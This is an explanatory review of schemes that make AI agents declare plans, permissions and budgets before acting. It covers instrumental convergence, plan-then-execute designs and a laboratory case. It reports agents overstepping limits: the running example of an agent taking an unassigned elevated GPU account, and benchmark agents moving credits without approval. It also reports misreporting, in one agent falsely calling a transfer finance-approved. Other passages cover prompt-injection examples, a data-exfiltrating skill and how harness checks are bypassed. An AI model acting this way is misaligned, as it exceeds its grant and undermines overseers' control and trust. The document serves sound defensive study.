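# Requiring AI agents to disclose plans, permissions and resource needs before they act

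## Why agents are asked to declare plans before acting

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. It can edit files, run programs, send messages or spend money on a user's behalf. Advance declaration is a way of controlling such agents. Before acting, the agent must submit a declaration of the steps it plans, the permissions it needs and the resources it will use, and a person or a second program decides whether it may go ahead. This is appealing because a user who looks only at the finished work learns of a wrong step too late to stop it. It is not obvious that a declaration would reveal the wrong step beforehand. That depends on how agents work and why they take steps that nobody requested.

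### Agents, harnesses and grants

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, adopt the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". For example, if a user wants next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet, a program sends the model the request, the earlier conversation, stored notes about the user and descriptions of the available tools, all as text. The model replies with text. If the reply contains a tool call, which is a request for one action such as a shell command, a file edit or a web request, the program carries out the action and adds the result to the text. It then sends the longer text back to the model, which produces the next step. In this example, the model might first call a tool to fetch the forecast, then call another to write it to a file. The loop stops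 when the model signals completion or the program reaches a fixed number of steps.

The harness is the program around the model (Pirch and colleagues call it the runtime). A language model on its own only produces text, so its tool calls have no effect on a file or an account until the harness passes them on, and the harness can also block them. Pirch and colleagues compare this arrangement to an operating system. The model is like an untrusted user, the tools are like the requests that ordinary programs make of the system, and the harness is like the kernel, the core component that decides which requests go through.

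A permission is a right to do one kind of thing, such as reading a folder or using an account. The grant is the whole set of actions and resources that the user or organisation has authorised for the task. What an agent can technically do often differs from what its grant covers. For example, a password may open ten projects when the task concerns one. Least privilege, an old rule in computer security, guards against this by requiring that a program hold only the permissions its job needs. But nobody knows the exact needs of an open-ended task in advance, which is one reason to ask the agent to state them.

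### A training job and a quota

Take an organisation with a shared computing cluster. A user tells an agent to submit a training job before a deadline. The job needs GPUs, the processors on which developers train machine-learning models, and the agent has an assigned account with a quota, a limit on how much GPU capacity it may use. Asked for its goal, the agent truthfully answers that it will submit the job before the deadline. Then it finds that the quota is too small. The official way out is to request more quota or a higher priority and wait for the answer. But the cluster's tools also let the agent choose which account to submit under, and one of the choices is an elevated account that nobody assigned to it. (The case follows a task in the benchmark that Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, built to measure such shortcuts.)

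Using the elevated account would be an instrumental step, which an agent takes because it helps reach the goal, not because anyone asked for it. Most instrumental steps are harmless and even necessary, such as reading the job's configuration file before submitting it. Using the account would be an instrumental escalation, because it takes access or resources beyond the grant. It would also be an overeager action, meaning an out-of-scope action in the course of a harmless request with no attacker involved. The two terms overlap, but an agent that tidies away old files nobody mentioned is overeager without gaining any access or resources.

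The agent's answer about its goal was true throughout, but it was useless for spotting the escalation. The agent could shrink the job to fit the quota, ask for more quota, ask the user to have the deadline moved, or take the other account. The goal of all these plans is to "submit the job before the deadline", so a reviewer who wants to tell them apart has to ask how the agent plans to achieve it.

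Even asking an agent how it will do a task may come too early. At the outset the natural plan is to submit under the assigned account, and an agent that declares this plan is leaving nothing out. It has a reason to consider the elevated account only when it meets the obstacle. Pirch and colleagues describe a related problem with skills, the packaged descriptions of how to do a job that developers give to agents. The model picks its tool calls while running, so the same skill can lead to different calls in different contexts, though people commonly take a skill for a fixed workflow. A plan in ordinary prose presumably fixes an agent's actions no more firmly than a skill does.

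### Instrumental convergence and its critics

The idea that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps predates language-model agents. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". One is a drive to acquire resources. In a talk on the paper, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained that more space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a text from Omohundro's website, has an example close to the GPU job, in which a chess robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and will therefore develop subgoals to get more.

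*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the instrumental convergence thesis its standard wording. The thesis holds that certain things raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He cautions that an agent that recognises these reasons may still be hard to predict, because it may find ways of pursuing resources that do not readily occur to people. A reviewer reading an agent's declaration can therefore expect it to seek computing power without foreseeing that it will do so through a second account.

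Several philosophers have since disputed the inference that agents will pursue something because it would help them achieve their goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what is rational to pursue. He writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the odds of failure. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for hoarded resources, since collecting them would delay the milk. When Gallow models an agent with randomly drawn desires, he finds some biases towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires and keep more choices open later, but none towards acquiring resources as such. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes the same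 distinction and adds that agents have several goals at once. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

Defenders of the thesis tend to defend a weaker version of it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models an agent as facing a tree of choices and chance events and asks what it would do if its ranking of the outcomes were random. He concludes that there is some truth in calling power a convergent goal. But without substantive information about the agent's final goals, many of its options cannot be ranked by power, and the thesis then predicts nothing about the choice between them. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which an agent with a cluster login does not have. *The Veto Variable*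 (2026) includes a reply to Gallow but concedes that an argument which gives the direction of a pressure without its size yields "an incentive, not a prediction". According to *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), the critiques do not remove the safety concern, but they change what its proponents have to show by experiment.

On the inference itself the critics seem right. Much of their fire, however, is aimed at arguments about superintelligence and human extinction, and a declaration scheme needs far less than those arguments do. It needs only the possibility that an agent will sometimes find a step beyond its grant worth taking. Gallow's own tools show when. Let $V$ be the value that the agent places on getting the job in on time, $p_o$ the chance of doing so by the official route, $p_e$ the chance with the elevated account, and $c$ the weight it gives to staying within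 the grant, including any risk of trouble afterwards. An agent that maximises expected value takes the elevated account when

$$(p_e - p_o)\,V > c.$$

Suppose that before the agent discovers the quota problem, $p_o$ is 0.90 and $p_e$ is 0.95, so the shortcut gains only $0.05V$. Once the quota turns out to be too small, $p_o$ falls to 0.10 and the gain rises to $0.85V$. An agent with $c = 0.3V$ avoids the shortcut in the first situation and takes it in the second, though it truthfully states the same goal in both. The milk example works because extra resources only slow the errand down, whereas the obstacle in the GPU case makes them the fastest way to finish. Real language models may not weigh options like this, and Thorstad points out that treating artificial agents as optimisers of goals is an assumption. But the example shows that a reviewer can learn little from an agent's goal without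 knowing $c$ or what the agent will run into.

### Why a step goes undeclared

An undeclared step is an action the agent takes that nothing in its declaration covers. An agent can end up taking one in at least three ways, which call for different remedies.

An agent may leave a step out of its declaration because it did not foresee needing it. This is the GPU case as described so far, and it is probably common. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used language models to help audit the runs in which agents had taken shortcuts. They counted 83 shortcuts that clearly served the task, and in 74 of these the agent had tried the official route first. This is consistent with agents discovering the shortcut late, although an agent could also have had it in reserve all along. If the agent discovers the step late, better questions at the start would help little, and it needs a way to revise its declaration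 partway through the task.

An agent may foresee a step and leave it out of its plan because it doesn't think the step is worth mentioning. If it sees accounts as interchangeable settings, it treats the choice of account as a detail, like the name of a log file. In one benchmark run, an agent moved 500 credits out of another team's budget without the required approval and wrote that Finance would reconcile the transfer later. It did not hide the transfer, but it treated the breach as routine bookkeeping. A declaration form with a compulsory field for the account, or for the source of any funds, would help prevent this sort of omission, provided the form's designer thought to include the right field.

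The agent may also have hidden the step. Omohundro predicted in his talk that a sufficiently intelligent system would treat barriers to its goals "as problems to solve", and a reviewer is a barrier. The evidence from current agents is less clear. Another agent in the benchmark falsely described an unauthorised transfer as finance-approved, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not regard such mismatches as proof of deliberate deception. A lie and a muddled summary can look identical. A form cannot reveal a hidden step, because the agent fills it in, so catching one requires a check that does not rely on the agent's word.

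### The five stages of a scheme

A full scheme has five stages, and the GPU job can pass through all of them.

1. Declare. The agent states that it will read the job's configuration, submit one job under its assigned account and use at most 40 GPU-hours. The last item is a resource budget, a declared upper limit on money, computing, time or anything else that the task uses up.
2. Review. A person or a reviewing model compares the declaration with the grant. The point at which execution stops until the reviewer says yes is an approval gate.
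3. Bind. The harness links the approval technically to the approved action, so that nothing else can run under it. Approval of "submit the job" without any such binding would also let through a submission under the elevated account.
4. Execute. The agent carries out the plan, and the harness keeps a record of its tool calls. Plan adherence is the degree to which those actions carry out the declared steps.
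5. Amend. When the quota proves too small, the agent stops, declares what it now proposes to do and waits for a fresh decision.

In this example, nearly everything depends on the last stage, amendment. The first declaration was honest and complete when the agent wrote it, and the reviewer was right to approve it. Only an amendment would bring the elevated account to anyone's notice before the agent uses it. But amending takes time, which the agent lacks. A reviewer who takes two hours to answer lowers $p_o$ still further, so a slow scheme adds to the pressure to go around it.

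### Enforced and merely requested declarations

A developer can set up these stages in two ways that look alike from outside. The simpler way is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the agent to state its plan and wait for approval before acting. The model may well comply, but if it sends a tool call without waiting, the harness runs the call like any other. Pirch and colleagues make this point about the text files that steer OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and similar agents. Safety instructions in those files are only suggestions, because nothing but the model enforces them and text that enters the conversation later can override them.

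In the enforced form the harness holds back every tool call until an approved declaration exists, and afterwards blocks calls that fall outside it. For the GPU job this could be as plain as reading the account name in each submission and stopping any name except the assigned one. It then makes no difference whether the agent overlooked the matter, thought it trivial or lied about it. (Products that ship with such controls usually offer permission modes, settings that decide which tool calls run freely, which go to review and which the harness refuses.)

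Enforcement has its own weaknesses. The checking code has to be out of the agent's reach, and often it is not. In all four OpenClaw-style agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the controls on file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. An agent with a general-purpose shell may also reach the cluster through a command that the harness does not recognise as a job submission. And a harness can check the agent's actions only against its declaration. If the agent declares that it will submit the job "under an account with sufficient quota" and the reviewer approves this, the declaration covers the elevated account and the harness allows the escalation.

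## Plan-then-execute designs

A harness can compare a tool call with a declaration only if the declaration is definite enough. Plan-then-execute designs meet this requirement by having the software carry out the same list of steps that the reviewer reads. Most of their designers were trying to solve problems other than instrumental escalation, which limits what the designs can do about it.

### Planner and executor

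In the usual agent loop, called ReAct (short for "reason and act"), the model picks each action after seeing the previous result, so there is no plan to review at the outset. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, describe the plan-then-execute alternative as a division of labour.

A planner, usually a capable language model, receives the user's request and writes the complete plan before any tool runs. The plan may be a numbered list in ordinary language or a structured file that describes each step and names the tool it requires. A verifier (a person, another model or a rule-checking program) may then inspect the plan. An executor then carries out the steps one at a time by calling the tools. Because the planner has already done the difficult reasoning, the executor can be a small, cheap model or even a simple loop of ordinary code.

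For the GPU job, the plan might have three steps: read the job's configuration file, submit one job under the assigned account, and report the job number to the user. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving the executor only the tools that its current step requires. While reading the configuration file, the executor would have no tool for submitting jobs.

The main security argument for plan-then-execute designs is that they limit prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page, email or file, hoping an agent will treat it as an instruction. A ReAct agent chooses its next action after reading the page, so the planted text can supply that action, whereas a plan-then-execute agent settles its steps before opening the page. Del Rosario and colleagues call this control-flow integrity, meaning that outside data cannot change which operations run or in what order. The data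 can still corrupt the material those operations handle. In their example, an agent plans to find a company report on the web and email a summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website can get a malicious message into that email even though the agent follows its plan exactly.

The guarantee also depends on how specific the steps are. Del Rosario and colleagues allow the executor to be a ReAct agent that works freely on one step at a time. If the step is "get the job submitted", such an executor could choose the elevated account without departing from the plan.

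### Prose plans in Claude Code

Many programmers know the idea from the plan mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent reads the user's files, explores with shell commands and writes a plan in ordinary prose, which the user can edit, approve or send back. xAI's *Plan Mode* documentation recommends using a similar feature when requirements are unclear and skipping it for obvious bug fixes. The plan is meant to reveal misunderstandings before the agent acts on them. *Plan Mode*, an independent analysis of Claude Code's program code, gives the example of an agent that rebuilds a login system with one technology when the user wanted another. Without a plan, the user might notice only after dozens of files have changed.

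According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code in plan mode normally blocks edits to the user's source files until the user approves the plan. It restricts shell commands less, since the agent needs some of them to explore. By default, where the feature is available, a separate classifier model reviews these commands and lets those it approves run. Otherwise, Claude Code asks the user about any command outside a built-in read-only set. An agent can therefore run programs before anyone has approved its plan. Anthropic also applies plan mode to subagents, which do parts of the main agent's work, so that delegation does not bypass the review.

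The harness does not enforce plan mode's blocks in terminal sessions where the user has made "bypass permissions" mode available, which removes nearly all permission prompts. The model still receives an instruction to plan without editing, but if it attempts an edit anyway, the edit runs.

In December 2025 the programmer Armin Ronacher concluded in his blog post *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* that the feature restrained the model only through a short prompt telling it not to use the file-writing tools, which stayed available during planning. The later *Plan Mode* analysis found that the permission system did intercept writes. Anthropic may have changed the software in between. Ronacher also writes that he habitually gives the agent all permissions, and the blocks do not apply in such sessions today.

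According to Anthropic, approving a plan takes the session out of plan mode and into the permission mode that goes with the option the user chose. The user can approve and start in auto mode, where the classifier reviews actions in the user's place, or approve and check each edit by hand. If the session was started with bypass permissions on, the first option instead turns off all further prompts. Approval does not turn the plan's steps into a list of permitted calls. In the version that the *Plan Mode* analysis covers, the harness handed the approved plan back to the model as text, with a note that the model could refer to it if needed.

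Suppose the user approves a plan that names the assigned account, and the agent later tries to submit under the elevated one. The chosen mode determines which checks apply to that call. Auto mode's classifier might well stop it, because Anthropic designed the classifier to block actions that escalate beyond the user's request. With bypass permissions on, almost nothing would stop it. The review before approval does have some effect, since users reject 20% of the shortest plans and 50% of the longest, according to a comment in the program code. But a user who has approved a careful plan may believe that the harness will now hold the agent to it, when in Claude Code keeping to the plan depends mostly on the model.

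### Plans as programs in CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, leaves much less to the model. To resist prompt injection, it has the planner write the plan as a program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which presents an extension to CaMeL, describes how the original system divides the work between two language models. The privileged model sees the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes the plan in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, called the interpreter, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

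If a user asks an agent to tell Bob about a meeting at three o'clock, the privileged model writes a three-line program. The first line fetches the messages from a chat channel, the second asks the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in them, and the third emails him about the meeting. If someone has planted the instruction "forward this channel to me" among the messages, the program does not change and the channel is not forwarded, because the privileged model never reads the messages.

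The planted text could, however, cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL therefore tracks the data as well as the steps, tagging every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that takes the call, its arguments and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny". For instance, a policy could deny any call that would send something to an address taken from untrusted text.

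A program written in advance needs a branch for every situation that calls for different behavior. This is manageable on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents on everyday tool tasks with injected instructions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that 242 AgentDojo plans averaged 4.9 tool calls, 3.7 branches and 52 lines of code. Plans for computer-use agents, which operate ordinary desktop software, were much longer. The 886 plans from an adapted version of CaMeL averaged 41.1 tool calls, 39.7 branches and 213 lines. About two in five of those branches depended on what the agent would observe while carrying out the plan. The planner therefore has to guess what will be on screens it has not seen, and anyone reviewing the plan has to read all of those guesses.

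CaMeL also checks each call against its policies only when the program reaches that call. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team's agent that must analyse an alert and then isolate the affected machine from the network, which requires approval from the incident-response staff. If the plan has no approval step, CaMeL detects this only after a long and expensive analysis. Their extension, CaMeLoT, translates the program into a diagram of its possible states and checks every path through it against rules about order, such as "no isolation without prior approval", before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends it back to the planner to repair. Because CaMeLoT allows for loops running any number of times, it sometimes rejects safe plans.

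### Checking plans against rules in Soteria

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a check of the plan with a check of every call. In its main examples, an agent breaks its organisation's rules while trying to be useful, with no attacker involved. For instance, an airline agent cancels a booking without first confirming that the passenger is eligible. This problem is closer to overeager action than any problem CaMeL addresses.

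First, a language model translates the organisation's written policies into formal rules, and people correct the result. The planner then writes its plan as a set of states connected by tool calls, with conditions that determine which connection to take. A verification program checks that every call meets its tool's requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck and that every path through it obeys the rules. In one example, a plan looks up a reservation, checks that the customer booked it within the last 24 hours and cancels it. The airline's policy also requires a check that no flight on the booking has already flown. The plan omits that check, so Soteria rejects it and reports the broken rule to the planner. If the planner still has no fully verified plan after a fixed number of retries (eight in the experiments), Soteria goes ahead with the best partly verified one.

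During execution, a monitor compares each proposed call with the rules and the record of earlier calls, and blocks any call that would break a rule. In the default mode, calls don't have to be in the plan. For example, if a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, but the plan covers only the cancellation, the monitor allows the undeclared lookup because it breaks no rule. Soteria also has a strict mode that permits only calls the plan covers, so the monitor would block the lookup.

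He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks: 50 in airline service, 114 in retail service and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and file-handling jobs. With Soteria, none of the models broke any rules. The results for two of the models, both from Anthropic, show how Soteria affected task completion.

| Tasks and model | Completed, no enforcement | Completed without a violation, no enforcement | Completed without a violation, Soteria | Cost per task, without and with Soteria |
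|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% | $0.08 / $0.13 |
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 / $0.80 |
| Retail, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6% | 31.6% | 56.1% | $0.07 / $0.20 |
| Retail, Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37 / $0.64 |
| Toolathlon, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.3% | 4.7% | 9.3% | $0.34 / $0.08 |
| Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97 / $0.43 |

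In the service tasks, Soteria made the agents more compliant and more successful, but they cost more to run because the planner writes a new plan at every conversation turn. On Toolathlon, agents completed fewer tasks with Soteria when completion was counted whether or not they followed the rules. Opus 4.6 finished 13 of the 43 tasks without restraints and 8 with Soteria. How much that loss matters depends on the rules, since an agent can break some of them and still do its job well. For example, one Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it.

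Planning contributed little to the perfect compliance score. He and colleagues added the parts of Soteria one at a time on the airline tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, there were 13 violations with unverified plans and 10 with verified plans. With Gemini 3 Flash, there were 27 and 24. Violations fell to zero for both models only when the monitor was switched on. Executors deviate from their plans, so even a flawless plan does not ensure compliance. The plan does help an agent continue after the monitor blocks a call, because the agent can look up what to do instead.

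A violation score at or near zero is nearly guaranteed, because the monitor enforces the same rules that He and colleagues used to count violations. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. Soteria can therefore make an agent follow written rules, but a harmful step that no rule covers would pass both checks.

### When the planner itself escalates

Suppose the planner suspects from the start that the quota will be too small and, without any planted text influencing it, writes "submit under the elevated account" into its first plan. CaMeL would keep outsiders from altering this plan, but would carry it out unless a policy forbade that account. Tracking the data would not help because, in CaMeLoT's version of the scheme, a value that the planner writes directly into the program counts as trusted, and the account name would be such a value.

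Soteria would reject the plan before any tool ran if one of its rules limited submissions to the assigned account. In Claude Code, the user would have to notice the account name in a page of prose and know it was wrong. The protection comes from the rule in Soteria and from the user in Claude Code. Fixing the plan in advance gives them something to inspect, but if an escalating step gets past them, it becomes part of the approved plan and a strict executor will carry it out.

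### The quota error

In the original version of the GPU example, the planner is not malicious. The user approves its three-step plan, but the second step, submitting the job, fails because of the quota. If the plan is strictly fixed, execution stops there because the executor has no step for handling the failure. The job misses its deadline, although nobody has exceeded the grant.

A more careful planner might have added a branch to request more quota and wait if the quota is too small. That works for obstacles the planner can foresee, but *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) explains why it does not work in general. A plan that provides for every possible failure must permit so many agents and actions that it hardly restricts anything. If the system instead writes new rules at each obstacle, based on what its agents have just reported, it becomes a ReAct agent again.

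Many systems do replan, however. When a step fails, the planner receives the error and writes new steps for the rest of the task. Del Rosario and colleagues count this as a strength because the planner can respond to a failure by "trying an alternative tool or modifying subsequent steps". In the GPU example, the planner could respond to a failed step by submitting under the elevated account, which would look like a sensible repair but was not in the plan the user approved. Unless the harness sends the revised plan back for review, the agent will carry it out under the user's approval of the original plan.

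Replanning also exposes the planner to planted text again, because the planner now reads what tools or other agents return. Mallick and colleagues built Kaer to counter this threat. In their setting, a central planner assigns steps to several agents, some of which may be malicious, and an agent can report a false failure along with instructions for "fixing" it. Under Kaer, an agent whose step has failed picks a reason from a fixed list, and the planner receives only that reason. The planner can then revise the unfinished steps using a fixed set of operations, and Kaer checks the new plan against policies that were in place from the beginning.

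On Cintra, a set of simulated tasks that Mallick and colleagues wrote to require replanning, Kaer blocked 92.3% of attacks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.0% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Magentic-One, an undefended system, blocked 35.0% and 47.8%. ControlValve, a defence that replans only within the limits of its original policy, blocked 69.8% and 80.4%. Without an attacker, Kaer completed 64.3% and 65.7% of the tasks, compared with 54.3% and 34.3% for ControlValve. At least on these tasks, an agent can revise its plan and keep most of its protection, and it finishes more work than one confined to its first policy. But Mallick and colleagues do not consider an agent that misuses a tool it is allowed to use. If the user has authorised the agent to submit jobs, and the account is just one detail of a submission, Kaer would accept the elevated account.

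Zhu and Wang (2026) address this gap in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*. They point out that a recovery step can use a permitted tool but extend its reach from one account to every account. In their scheme, the user approves a structured contract that lists the permitted sequences of actions, the resources and the conditions for finishing. Whenever the agent wants to add or replace a subgoal, it must show that the new version requires no more than the contract allows. A checker outside the model then permits the change, denies it, reports that it cannot decide, or suspends the task for reauthorisation if the rules or relevant circumstances have changed. If the contract listed only the assigned account, the checker would refuse the use of the elevated account when the agent proposed the new plan, before the agent submitted anything.

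Zhu and Wang tested this on 48 harmless cases and 48 in which the plan drifted outside the contract. The checker prevented every forbidden outcome in the drifting cases and let all the harmless ones finish. A rival checker that followed only the sequence of actions missed 11 cases, in which the violation lay in the resources used, in outdated information or in the way the agent combined results. The cases are small and use a fixed vocabulary, and somebody has to translate the user's request into that vocabulary first. Still, the results suggest that a contract has to cover resources as well as steps.

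### Failing, asking or improvising

When an agent meets an obstacle that its plan does not cover, it can stop, ask for approval of a revised plan, or revise the plan and carry on. On longer tasks, stopping leads to more failures and asking leads to more delay. Suppose that each step has an independent 2% chance of meeting such an obstacle. An agent that stops at the first obstacle completes a plan of $n$ steps with probability $0.98^n$, which is about 90% for five steps but only 45% for forty. An agent that asks each time, and always gets a workable answer, makes $0.02n$ requests on average, or 0.1 for the short task and 0.8 for the long one. If the reviewer takes two hours to answer, the long task is delayed by 1.6 hours on average, which may be enough to miss the deadline in the GPU example.

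Improvising is appealing because it avoids both drawbacks, but it gives up review just when the agent has a reason to escalate its access. Some designs record changes to the plan. Under the prompt in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the agent must note its full plan at the start and, when new information affects the plan, note what needs to change and why. It must also keep user interventions to a minimum. Such notes would help someone investigate the elevated account afterwards, but they do not delay the submission.

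The most promising compromise is to let the agent revise its plan freely within the grant and stop it only when a revision would exceed the grant. Kaer and the scheme of Zhu and Wang both work roughly like this. An agent could shrink the GPU job to fit the quota without asking, but it would need approval to use the elevated account. This keeps the number of requests low without leaving out the important ones. But the harness can distinguish the two revisions only if the grant states which accounts the agent may use and how much it may spend, in a form that a program can check. A prose plan usually doesn't state these limits in such a form, even if it is honest and carefully reviewed.

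## Declaring permissions and resource budgets

Software developers already have two ways to state permissions and limits so that a program can check them. A manifest lists in advance the permissions a program needs, and a resource budget limits the resources it can use. Both are older than language-model agents, and developers' experience with them suggests where an agent's declaration is likely to go wrong.

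### Manifests for apps, skills and tool servers

Every Android app comes with a manifest in which the developer lists permissions, such as reading the user's contacts or finding the phone's location. The operating system refuses any protected operation whose permission is missing from the list. Early versions of Android showed the list at installation, and the user had to accept all of it to install the app. Since 2015, the system has asked about the more sensitive permissions while the app is running.

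*Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) compared the permissions that 940 apps requested with those their code could use. About a third of the apps requested more than they needed, and the paper attributed much of the excess to poor documentation, which left developers guessing. Developers also have a reason to request too many, because an app that lacks a permission fails in front of its users, while an unnecessary permission causes no visible trouble. An agent that fills in a declaration has a similar incentive, because a missing permission will interrupt its task and an extra one has no consequence for it unless a reviewer objects.

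Over-requesting is also common in newer systems. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub held more permissions than they needed. The paper also describes a coding assistant that has to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. The assistant needs two read-only tools, but a common type of access token gives it about 40, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. A narrower token would be enough for the summary, but not for the next task, which might be to fix a failing build.

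An app does roughly the same job every day, but an agent's job changes with each request, and so do the permissions it should have under least privilege. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in skills, which can include programs as well as written instructions. One real skill, "deep-work", keeps a local record of the user's working sessions and draws a chart of them. It also instructs the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with details of the computer and its command history.

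Other cases are harder to judge because they depend on the user's request. Suppose a skill analyses a code repository and sends a report to a configured address. Sending the report is fine if the user asked for it, but excessive if the user wanted a summary of recent changes on their own machine. Wu and colleagues therefore count a sensitive action as over-privileged when the user's request does not authorise it, or when the agent could fulfil the request without it. A manifest that the developer writes at publication cannot make this distinction, because it must list "send reports" for both users.

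To see how common the problem is, they gathered 68,312 working skills from public marketplaces. Their software first flagged 8,328 skills for possible mismatches between their actions and their declared purpose. It then generated user requests, checked whether each request authorised the suspicious action, and replayed the skill without that action to see whether the task still succeeded. This confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 skills, just under one in ten of those gathered. The figure is an estimate because it relies on generated requests, and it leaves out anything that neither the skills' files nor the replays revealed. However, the software agreed closely with human labels on a test set of 200 skills.

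Tool servers are separate programs that offer tools to agents, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites earlier findings that these servers often run with broad access to their host machines. One remedy is to give each tool a manifest that lists the permissions it needs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a scheme called ETDI, in which the tool's provider signs a numbered version of its definition, including the required permissions. The signature lets a user confirm who wrote the list, but the list may still include permissions the tool doesn't need. It may also become outdated, because a tool can start forwarding data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same. Enforcing the manifest requires another program to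 block calls that it doesn't cover.

### Budgets and the banker's algorithm

Another difficulty with budgets is that several tasks may draw on the same pool. The pool may be able to cover each request on its own, but the requests together can leave every task stuck. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra addressed this in the 1960s with the banker's algorithm, which treats the system as a banker lending from limited capital. Every program declares in advance the most units it will ever hold, and returns them all when it finishes. Before granting another unit, the system checks that there would still be some order in which every program could receive its declared maximum and finish.

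Suppose the system has 12 units and three programs.

| Program | Holds now | Declared maximum | May still request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 7 |

The programs hold 9 of the 12 units, so 3 are free. This state is safe because every program can still finish. B can take the 2 units it may still need, finish and return 4, which leaves 5 free. A can then take 5, finish and return 10, which is more than the 7 that C may need.

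If C now asked for one more unit and the system agreed, C would hold 3 and only 2 would be free. B could take those 2, finish and return 4. But A might then need 5 more and C might need 6 more, so the system could not guarantee that either would finish. Because that state would be unsafe, the banker's algorithm makes C wait even though units are free. An unsafe state does not always lead to deadlock, because A or C may finish without claiming its maximum. If both claim their maximum, each waits forever for units that the other holds.

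The algorithm relies on the declared maxima. If B in the earlier safe state really needs 6 units, not the 4 it declared, and nothing stops it from taking them, then B needs 4 more, A needs 5 and C needs 7. Only 3 are free, so no program is guaranteed to finish, even though the system classed this state as safe. A declared maximum therefore helps only if the system refuses any request above it. Had B declared 6 from the start, the algorithm would never have let the programs reach this state, so one of them would have had to wait earlier. Unlike padding an app's manifest, padding a budget can make programs wait, though not necessarily the program that padded it.

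Dijkstra's units, like memory, can be reused when a program finishes, but money and GPU-hours are used up, so changing the order in which tasks finish cannot make an overcommitted pool sufficient. If the 12 units were GPU-hours, the organisation could guarantee the full declared amount to only one of the three programs, because any two of the maxima add up to more than 12. The earlier training job's declaration of "at most 40 GPU-hours" is useful to the cluster's owner only if the cluster sets those hours aside and stops the job when they run out.

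Agents can also exceed a budget together even when each stays within its own limit. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent with permission to buy one item passes the task to two others, each with permission to buy one. Both follow their instructions, and the user ends up with two items. To prevent this, the system has to check the remaining allowance and reserve it in a single indivisible step, so that none is left for the second agent.

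Retries cause similar trouble, because when a purchase times out, the shop may or may not have processed it. Ordinary software handles this by giving both attempts the same identifier, so the shop can recognise the duplicate. But an agent may respond to the timeout by changing the order, splitting it or switching to another tool, so the new attempt no longer looks like a repeat. Zhou and Zhang recommend that the system keep counting the item as possibly bought until the outcome is known.

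### An injection budget in a laboratory

A chemistry laboratory in Toronto has used a declared budget. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) connected an agent to an instrument that separates and identifies the chemicals in a sample. The agent had to find which of several oxidants produced the most of a particular dye. People had prepared 28 samples, and the agent decided which to measure next. Each measurement used one injection of a sample into the instrument.

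Before starting, the agent drafted a plan, which the researcher saw as an approval card. The card named the wells the agent could use, the objective, the measurement method and the maximum number of injections. Once the researcher approved it, the agent could work without asking again, and it once went almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher. The laboratory's software checked every submission against the approved limits, and the agent had no other route to the instrument.

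The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. One was an attempt to inject a sample before the researcher had enabled that permission. The others had more routine causes, such as duplicate requests, a full queue or another session using the instrument. None of the 12 involved an unapproved well or method, or an injection over the budget. The agent evidently stayed well within its limits, but the campaign did little to test them.

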